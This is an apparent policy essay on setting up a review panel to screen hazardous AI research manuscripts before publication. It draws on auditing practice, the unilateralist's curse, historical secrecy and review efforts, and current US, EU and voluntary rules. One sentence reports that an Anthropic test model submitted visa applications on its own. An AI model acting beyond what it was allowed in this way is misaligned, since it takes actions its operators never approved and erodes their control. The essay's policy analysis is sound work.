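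The auditor should also read a random sample of complete files each year, including clearances. If four of the year's 40 files contained a serious mistake, a sample of ten would have a 70 percent chance of including at least one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of AI companies, recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It recommends that reports follow a standard structure covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The public would get a redacted version, while boards and sometimes regulators would get the full one. For a hazard panel, the auditor should decide on the redactions after asking the submitting authors what would be dangerous to reveal.

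### Signs of capture, overload and excessive caution

Some problems show up in the panel's ordinary records before an audit finds them. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to read the files, not proof of a problem.

| Problem | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by companies | Large funders' manuscripts clear more often than universities' | The funders send less dangerous work |
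| Capture by companies | Reviewers take jobs at labs whose papers they handled leniently | Few other employers need their skills |
| Overload | Written reasons get shorter or repeat earlier cases | The manuscripts are similar |
| Overload | Restrictions pass their reconsideration dates without a review | The authors haven't resent the file |
| Excessive caution | The panel renews almost every restriction | Defenders still have no remedy |
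| Excessive caution | Reviewers restrict planted papers that are harmless | The test was badly written |

Machine-written reviews are another sign of overload, but they are hard to identify. ICLR received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people for its 2026 conference, too many for its organizers to check by hand. They ran two automated detectors and alerted area chairs only when both flagged a review as entirely machine-written, because detectors make many mistakes. A panel with 40 cases a year can ask the reviewer to explain a suspect review.

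A fall in submissions could result from any of these problems, or from companies producing less hazardous work. The panel can't tell which if companies interpret a vague rule about what to send. GAO found this weakness at HHS, where funding agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pathogens. One expert thought the phrase could mean more likely than not, while others might read it as certain. A hazard panel should list the kinds of work that companies must submit, and have its auditor check a sample of the papers that companies published without review.

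## What earlier review bodies could make scientists and firms do

A company that publishes without review can undo a restriction that every other company respects. Suppose five labs independently discover the flaw-finding method, and each has a 10 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so the chance that the method becomes public is 41 percent. If each lab has that 10 percent chance every year, the chance that the method becomes public within three years is 79 percent.

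If five labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing the method, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 percent. A panel that persuades four of them to withhold it cuts that to 10 percent. But a lab that refuses is probably keener to publish than the others. If it has a 30 percent chance of publishing and the other four have 5 percent each, the chance that at least one publishes is 43 percent, and persuading the four only reduces it to 30 percent.

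### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that too many hazardous results would become public even if every lab cared only about the common good. When any one of several people can take an action alone, whoever most overestimates its benefits decides for everyone, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

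In their model, publishing a result has a true value V*, its benefits minus its harms. Each lab's estimate of that value is V* plus a random error, and the lab publishes if its estimate is above zero. F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. When V* is negative, the chance that a given lab publishes by mistake is p = 1 − F(−V*). With N labs making independent errors, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for leaks.

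A majority vote largely solves this problem, because the outcome then depends on the middle estimate instead of the highest. The table applies the model to five labs whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| True value of publishing | One given lab favors it | At least one of five does | A majority of five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.28 (harmful) | 10% | 41% | 1% |
| −1 (harmful) | 16% | 58% | 3% |
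| −0.25 (slightly harmful) | 40% | 92% | 32% |
| +1 (beneficial) | 84% | Over 99% | 97% |

Voting stops nearly all the clearly harmful papers and wrongly withholds about 3 percent of the clearly beneficial ones. It works less well if the labs make the same mistake, such as when they all rely on one flawed test of what attackers can do. The model also leaves out money, and a lab that expects a paper to attract customers or recruits has another reason to publish it.

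Bostrom and colleagues consider two alternatives to voting. The labs could share their data and reasoning until they agree, but sharing the data may spread the hazard. Or each lab could require a larger expected benefit before publishing, because its decision matters only if all the others have decided not to publish. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 with two labs and 1 with four. Raising the threshold requires no communication, so it could help a lab that doesn't know who else has the same result, though few people could do the calculation for a real paper.

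A hazard panel is closer to what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, in which people accept a group's decision without having to agree with it. They summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They also suggest that if a country wants to vote on a climate-engineering project but will go ahead whatever the result, the other countries might fairly exclude it from the vote. Similarly, a panel could refuse to let a lab help choose its members unless the lab agrees to follow the panel's rulings.

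The curse also applies when any one person can block an action. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless papers, and one objection is enough to restrict a paper, the panel will restrict 41 percent of the harmless papers. Majority rule avoids both this error and the opposite one, which occurs when any one person can act alone.

Some people doubt that unilateral action is a problem. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises an objection that Bostrom and colleagues concede has some force, which is that history may not support their argument, since people now admire many who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed it. They suggest that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failures,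 and that past dissenters may have faced so much pressure to conform that the unilateralist's curse did some good by offsetting it.

Neither argument is based on a count of good and bad cases. But Ellsberg exposed what officials had hidden, which is quite different from publishing a method of attack. A hazard panel can weaken the objection by never restricting evidence of a company's misconduct, except for technical details that would help an attacker.

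### Five attempts at review

Since 1939, scientists and firms have tried several ways to get everyone to accept review. The table separates what each review body could do itself from the pressure others applied.

| Attempt | Reviewers | Own power | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | The physicists themselves | None | Fear of war; some journals | One team refused, and the pact collapsed |
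| Uranium committee, 1940 | Physicists | None | War in Europe; journals | 237 journals cooperating within a year |
| Cryptography review, from 1981 | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Advice only | Export and secrecy laws; research grants | About 46 papers reviewed by 1982, two flagged |
| H5N1 review, 2011–2012 | The NSABB | Advice only | The studies' funder; two journals; Dutch export law | Two papers held for months; advice then reversed |
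| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), from 1979 | Its own inspectors and staff from other operators | Pressure through chief executives | A regulator; insurance | Every US nuclear station represented in 2010 |

### The fission pact of 1939

In 1935 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, proposed that researchers share dangerous nuclear results only with colleagues in a few countries. Leading British physicists thought his ideas unworkable and disliked secrecy. The discovery of uranium fission made the matter urgent, because a bomb might be possible if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others.

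Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying fission. He raised the possibility of secrecy and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks. In March, Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

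Enrico Fermi, who led similar work at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" But when Szilard and another physicist, Edward Teller, pressed him in March, Fermi said he would accept the majority's wish, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. This was moral deference of the kind Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

On March 31 Szilard's friends sent a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first, and the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr went along, though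 he doubted that the work would stay secret.

Joliot's team refused in early April. They had several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science.
- The team feared losing credit to others, and with it the money to develop nuclear power.
- They doubted that every laboratory would keep such a pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia.
- They expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
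- An American news release had wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery.

Szilard explained that the Washington result was harmless, but Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". Smyth gives a slightly different account in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, in which Joliot apparently refused because of a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. In both versions, Joliot had some reason to think the Americans were not keeping it themselves.

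After his refusal, Columbia's physicists published too, because they saw no point in keeping a secret that the French team would reveal. On April 22 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits the French results with prompting official research programs in Britain and Germany.

Joliot's distrust was reasonable given what he knew. Some of it might have been avoided if Fermi or Bohr had written to him, or if the promised cable had arrived before he published. Someone the labs already trust should invite them to join a hazard panel, and each lab should be able to see that the others have signed. But the physicists were asking a handful of laboratories for a favor among colleagues, while an AI company might have to justify the same favor to its investors.

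### The uranium committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States kept publishing. A federal uranium committee did little about it. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

Some physicists had already begun withholding their work. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis. Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia asked.

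Authors couldn't always recognize a hazard themselves. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Louis Turner of Princeton had written a paper predicting the remaining steps, without realizing that it described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

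Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had joined a division of the National Research Council, which advises the government. He proposed a committee to control what American journals published, then wrote to editors asking them to send it papers on fission. Members read the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

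Weart reports that the committee had complete control over American publications on fission within a few weeks, but gives no count of the papers it read or withheld. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* reports that a larger committee took over in June and that within a year 237 journals, covering every field related to defense, were cooperating with it. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so much new research was secret.

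The committee could not punish anyone. Editors could refuse to print a paper, and they cooperated because German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The promise of eventual credit also helped. Szilard thought young physicists deserved extra pay too, because they were giving up publications before they had made their names.

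Secrecy may have mattered a great deal. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But nobody in New York could have known that the Germans would make this mistake. Rival AI labs can repeat many software experiments faster than physicists could build a reactor, so a hazard panel shouldn't count on a competitor's error lasting years.

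AI also lacks the committee's two main advantages. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, whereas AI researchers can post a paper online themselves. The physicists shared an enemy, while many AI companies see each other as the main competition.

### Voluntary review of cryptography

Cryptographers tried something closer to routine review by a hazard panel, with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, as the reviewer. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at a planned symposium might violate export law. The agency's director later denied trying to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own. Around the same time, the US patent office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them an encryption device by George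 Davida, a professor in Milwaukee. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also thought researchers would be more willing to cooperate with a voluntary system.

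Under their 1981 proposal, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a second review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the outcome. Eight members accepted the plan. Davida objected that it might lead to compulsory controls, and that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems.

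*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the system had handled about 46 papers by 1982. The NSA saw a security problem in only two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so many authors were evidently willing to take part. Wallerstein doesn't say how many did not take part.

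The NSA read papers at the same time as the journals and rarely asked for anything, so taking part was little trouble for researchers. Some also faced pressure from the National Science Foundation, which funded much of this research and let the NSA comment on grant proposals. One grant required the researcher to report results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology negotiated different wording for its own researcher, though it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists.

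The NSA remained dissatisfied because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through. A voluntary system is weakest against such papers because their authors have the most to gain from publishing quickly. The system handled 44 harmless papers and two negotiable ones smoothly, but that is little evidence of what a blockbuster's author would do.

Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and few of their papers caused problems. The NSA also used cryptography, so it could compare a manuscript with its own secret knowledge. An AI hazard panel would deal with far more authors, and the comparable knowledge belongs to companies.

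The NSA also had a conflict of interest as a reviewer. Publishing strong codes could make it harder for the agency to read foreign messages, but American businesses needed such codes to prevent fraud. A panel run by a government that wants to use AI for cyberattacks would have a similar conflict over the flaw-finding manuscript. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that a 1982 academy review had warned against "security through secrecy" in general, because it would eventually weaken American technology and so harm security.

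### How the NSABB reversed itself on H5N1

In the fall of 2011, the US biosecurity board, the NSABB, reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The board recommended publishing both papers without the details that would let someone copy the work. That decision was unanimous, according to a blog post introducing a report by *ScienceInsider* (2012).

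The board's advice wasn't binding, but it worked for several months because the funder and the journals supported it. NIH, which had paid for both studies, agreed with the board, and *Science* and *Nature* delayed publishing the papers, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

Kawaoka and Fouchier then revised their papers and presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012. The board met again on March 29 and 30. It unanimously approved Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to approve Fouchier's after further changes.

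NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's and minority's reasons. The majority thought the revised papers no longer gave enough information for near-term misuse, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that redaction might damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared to be about as dangerous as the natural strain, and that his paper would directly help someone make it. They also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations.

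All the board members wanted a secure way to share sensitive details with people who needed them, but nobody had built one, so they had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. The IBBIS system for the Paraphrase Project provided such a method in 2025, more than 13 years later.

One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, accused NIH officials of arranging the March meeting to produce a reversal. In a leaked letter, he called the agenda one-sided and complained that the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. He wanted "disinterested subject matter experts" instead. This account comes from CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), and Osterholm directed the center that publishes CIDRAP News.

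NIH rejected the charge, and its associate director for science policy said Osterholm had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka credited the reversal to a better understanding of how the research could help public health. The vote alone can't show who was right, because the board received new evidence and heard from a disputed set of advisers at the same time.

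When authors submit new evidence, a hazard panel could avoid some of this confusion by asking the original advisers what difference it makes before hearing from anyone else. The panel should also let dissenting members choose at least one of the outside experts.

In April, NIH accepted the board's new advice, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science* (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). Unlike the board, a government could enforce a delay. Both papers appeared later that year.

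An AI panel would have less support than the board did. The same agency funded both flu studies, and both authors wanted to publish in a leading journal, whereas a large AI company pays for its own research and needs no journal. Its work may also change more quickly. Fouchier told the March meeting about another mutation that was not in his paper, and Osterholm thought the next manuscript could revive the same dispute. An AI lab could produce a slightly different version of the flaw-finding method every few weeks, so a panel should rule on a line of research and have the authors return only when their work crosses a stated threshold.

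### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within weeks, executives at other nuclear companies were planning how to help each other with safety, which led to an institute called INPO. Its directors told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a briefing that, until the accident, the executives had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

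The inspectors INPO sends to nuclear plants include experienced staff on loan from other operators. INPO judges each plant against standards that the industry helped write and has agreed to meet. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that the operating companies oversee INPO but also gave it "ample authority" to press individual members to change. They accepted this because an accident at any one plant would affect them all.

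INPO relies on chief executives' embarrassment in front of their peers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the executives meet several times a year and must attend a session on the results of plant inspections. The results stay private, so managers have less reason to hide problems from the inspectors. One chief executive said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants. By then, executives from every US nuclear station took part.

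But INPO's members also had strong outside reasons to cooperate. The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and fines companies that break its rules, as GAO described in 1991, so a company that ignored INPO could face the regulator next. Devanney, a commentator who is scornful of the NRC's inspectors, argues that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO. He adds that federal law had made the operators each other's insurers, because they would share the cost of a major accident.

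INPO still exists, and it helped write the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Its survival and full membership show that companies accepted inspection, but not how many accidents it prevented. Regulation, better equipment and fear of another Three Mile Island could also have improved safety.

Safety standards can end up weak when the body that writes them also lobbies for the companies that must meet them, as the American Petroleum Institute did in offshore drilling. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so federal rules had the same weaknesses. A hazard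 panel should therefore stay separate from any group that lobbies for AI companies.

INPO is the best precedent for using staff from other companies, but it doesn't show that rivals can safely read each other's AI research. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer who learned how another company maintained its pumps couldn't help his employer take its customers, as an AI engineer who learns a rival's training method might. INPO's teams also try to spread good methods between plants, whereas a hazard panel tries to keep hazardous methods from spreading.

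Companies can't hide a nuclear plant or run one without a license, so INPO always knew whom it had to recruit. A hazard panel can't list every group capable of producing a dangerous AI paper. Nuclear companies also have a clearer shared interest in preventing accidents than AI labs have in preventing misuse. If criminals used one AI lab's published method to break into hospitals, its rivals might suffer from new regulation, or they might gain its customers.

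### Hold-outs outside the panel's reach

A panel could fail even if every leading lab complied, because someone it had not included could publish the hazardous information. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy was fueling the Cold War by keeping nuclear policy from public scrutiny, as Bostrom and colleagues recount.

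A university group or a small company could likewise assemble the flaw-finding method from public papers and release it. The panel's restriction may still be useful if outsiders are slower than its members. If outsiders take eight months longer, software makers can use that time to find and repair flaws with the members' help.

Before restricting a manuscript, the panel should therefore ask who outside its membership could produce the same result and how soon. If a capable hold-out is only a few weeks behind, giving defenders the method at once may do more good than spending those weeks trying to recruit the hold-out.

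## Giving a panel authority over AI companies today

An AI company in the United States or the European Union can normally publish a research paper without showing it to anyone first. A new hazard panel would therefore have to get its authority from somebody who already has some. The table lists six possible sources, what each could require of the flaw-finding model's developers, and how the developers could most easily avoid the requirement.

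| Source of authority | What it can compel | How a company escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | Review as a condition of acceptance | It posts the paper on its own website |
| Contracts | Submission, a waiting period and payment for a breach | It doesn't sign, or it leaves before publishing |
| Voluntary pledges | Nothing, though breaking one is embarrassing | It reads the pledge narrowly |
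| Statutes | At present, safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | It has nothing to escape, because none of these covers manuscripts |
| Government purchasing | Review of work the government pays for | It uses its own money, or turns down the contract |
| Insurance | Review as a condition of coverage or a lower premium | It pays more, or insures itself |

### Publication venues

NeurIPS can reject papers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that it use this power in stages. In the first year, authors who claim that a powerful model is safe would list each claim and choose whether to release the evidence publicly, show it to the confidential panel or withhold it entirely. A claim whose evidence was withheld entirely could appear in the paper only as background, and couldn't support a conclusion such as "below threshold". From the third year, each accepted paper would carry one of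 three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim".

The sanctions would depend on the offense. Authors who gave a poor reason for secrecy would have to revise the paper. If they refused a different disclosure level, their claim would count as weaker in the summary of the reviews. If they asked for confidential review in bad faith, NeurIPS would reject the paper and refer the matter to its senior program committee.

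One objection is that labs don't need NeurIPS because they can publish on their own sites or through governments. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs still send the conference their most significant technical work because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks, and that regulators recognize the difference. Their rules would apply only to authors who want that legitimacy. They add that if a lab can't show its evidence even in confidence, that fact helps readers judge the claim.

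That answer works well for safety claims, since a company that makes one wants people to believe it, but it works poorly for hazards. The developers of the flaw-finding model can prove that it works by selling it, and if NeurIPS rejects their paper, they can post the training method the same day. NeurIPS also lets authors post preprints before review, so a dangerous paper may be public before the organizers have seen it.

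A conference could close that last gap by refusing papers on listed subjects if the authors posted them before a hazard panel had cleared them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* adopted a similar rule in 1969 against papers whose findings had already appeared elsewhere. University researchers, who need publications to get jobs, would take such a rule seriously, but companies might not. The other leading conferences would also have to adopt it, or authors would go to the most lenient one. There is some precedent, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that ICML and ICLR copied a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. But filling in a checklist is much less of a burden on authors than waiting for a ruling.

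### Contracts

People can sign away a freedom to publish that a legislature would struggle to take from them. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing to the agency for review, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In 1980 the US Supreme Court still awarded the government everything he had earned from it, because he had skipped the review. A similar rule would suit a hazard panel, because the panel would not have to prove in open court that a paper was dangerous.

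A private panel couldn't count on such a generous remedy, because the court relied on Snepp's position of trust in the government. In ordinary contract disputes, American courts usually refuse to enforce a payment fixed in advance if it is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. The panel could hold a deposit from each company so that it wouldn't have to collect the money, but a court might order it to return a deposit that it considered a punishment. The contract should send disputes to a private arbitrator so that a lawsuit doesn't reveal the method.

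The exit terms matter as much as the penalty, because the contract gives the panel no authority if a company can resign and publish the next day. A company should have to give, say, six months' notice, and any restriction on a manuscript it has already submitted should outlast its membership. The contract should also cover subsidiaries. To limit antitrust risk, each company should sign with the panel and not with its rivals.

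The panel also has to find out when a company has broken the contract. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways governments could check compliance with a treaty limiting AI research, including review before publication. Two of the others would suit a private panel. At least five employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement, in this case that the company has submitted everything it should. The panel could also encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

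A panel couldn't match those rewards, but its contracts could at least give employees written permission to contact it. A recent dispute shows why they might want that. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for whistleblowers, reports that the company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that all three dispute this. Whoever is right, an employee who has followed the case may hesitate to tell a panel about a paper that her company failed to submit.

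### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the leaders of six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, and Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

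The accord fits on one page and asks each company to take four steps:

1. Adopt "robust internal controls" over its models.
2. Monitor those controls internally.
3. Have an independent external auditor assess whether they work.
4. Set up a committee of its board to consider the internal and external auditors' reports.

The controls are supposed to track what models can do and stop them from breaking into computer systems. None of the published descriptions mentions research papers.

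Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the accord only leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the passage on legislation vague and the whole document deliberately light-touch.

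Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". There is no public sign that he has appointed it. In early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal AI task force (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director run the task force's working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force may have taken the committee's place, but nobody appears to have said so.

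After a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and fix such behavior immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But the task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting, on October 15.

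On December 3 it agreed on deadlines with the six companies. By December 31, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance (White House wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

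A panel's founders could still use this process. A company writing internal standards anyway could promise in them to submit certain manuscripts to the panel, and its new auditor could check whether it did. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "biosecurity and dual-use applications", and the founders could ask the advisers to consider publication. They could also raise the panel's antitrust risk with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, who is a vice chair of the task force. The task force gave itself 120 days from its first meeting, or until about February 12, 2027.

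A June executive order doesn't help either. It invited companies to give security agencies early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, but the agencies can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more signatories but commits them to even less. Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement doesn't provide for review of manuscripts either.

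OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. A panel that recruited through only one of them would therefore miss at least one large developer.

Pledges can have legal effects even if nobody intended them to. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often used this power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. A company that publicly promised to submit its manuscripts and then didn't might face a similar complaint. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is harder for a promise about research papers than for one about personal data.

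### What state and EU laws require instead

None of the four main laws on advanced AI requires review before research is published.

| Law | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
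| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |

The details on the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All four laws concern models and how companies manage them. The EU Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The flaw-finding model's developers could publish their training method without breaking any of these laws, and the duty to report an incident would arise only after something had gone wrong.

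SB 53 offers an indirect way to give the panel authority. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company committed in its framework to submitting manuscripts on listed subjects to the panel, skipping the review could break state law without any new legislation. California would have to persuade a court that the clause belonged in a framework about catastrophic risk, which seems plausible for a paper on large-scale cyberattacks. The company could also delete the clause, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. A contract requiring six months' notice would make withdrawal much slower.

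These laws also miss small groups. New York's covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight high-end AI chips provide. A university department can afford that, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A government could read a published paper but would often not know about the research while it was under way.

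### Limits on prior restraint in the United States

A new statute could require companies to wait for the panel's permission. In the United States it would probably fail in court, because under the First Amendment courts strongly disfavor prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers and said the government carried a heavy burden to justify such an order. One influential opinion would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That standard would be hard to meet with a forecast that criminals might rebuild a model within a year.

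Two laws are exceptions. One is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a government document. It also lets the government ask a court to block publication. In March 1979 a federal judge relied on it to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the restraint was constitutional.

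The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order inventors not to disclose what is in their patent applications if disclosure would harm national security. The government applied this law to George Davida's encryption device. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and it gives up little by doing so if it planned to publish the method or keep it as a trade secret.

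Congress could write a similar law for a few kinds of AI research, but it would be harder to defend. Nuclear weapon designs have almost no civilian use, but defenders need the flaw-finding method. A judge would also ask whether an order could achieve anything if another lab was months away from the same result. The First Amendment might protect code too. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government's licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

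A law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it required the government to go to court to block a paper. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films and said that a censor must decide quickly and must itself go to court. On that model, a company would send certain manuscripts to the government, which would have perhaps two weeks to persuade a judge to block publication. If the government failed, the company could publish. Even this law would invite a challenge, and Trump, who has said he "will never stifle" AI, is unlikely to sign it.

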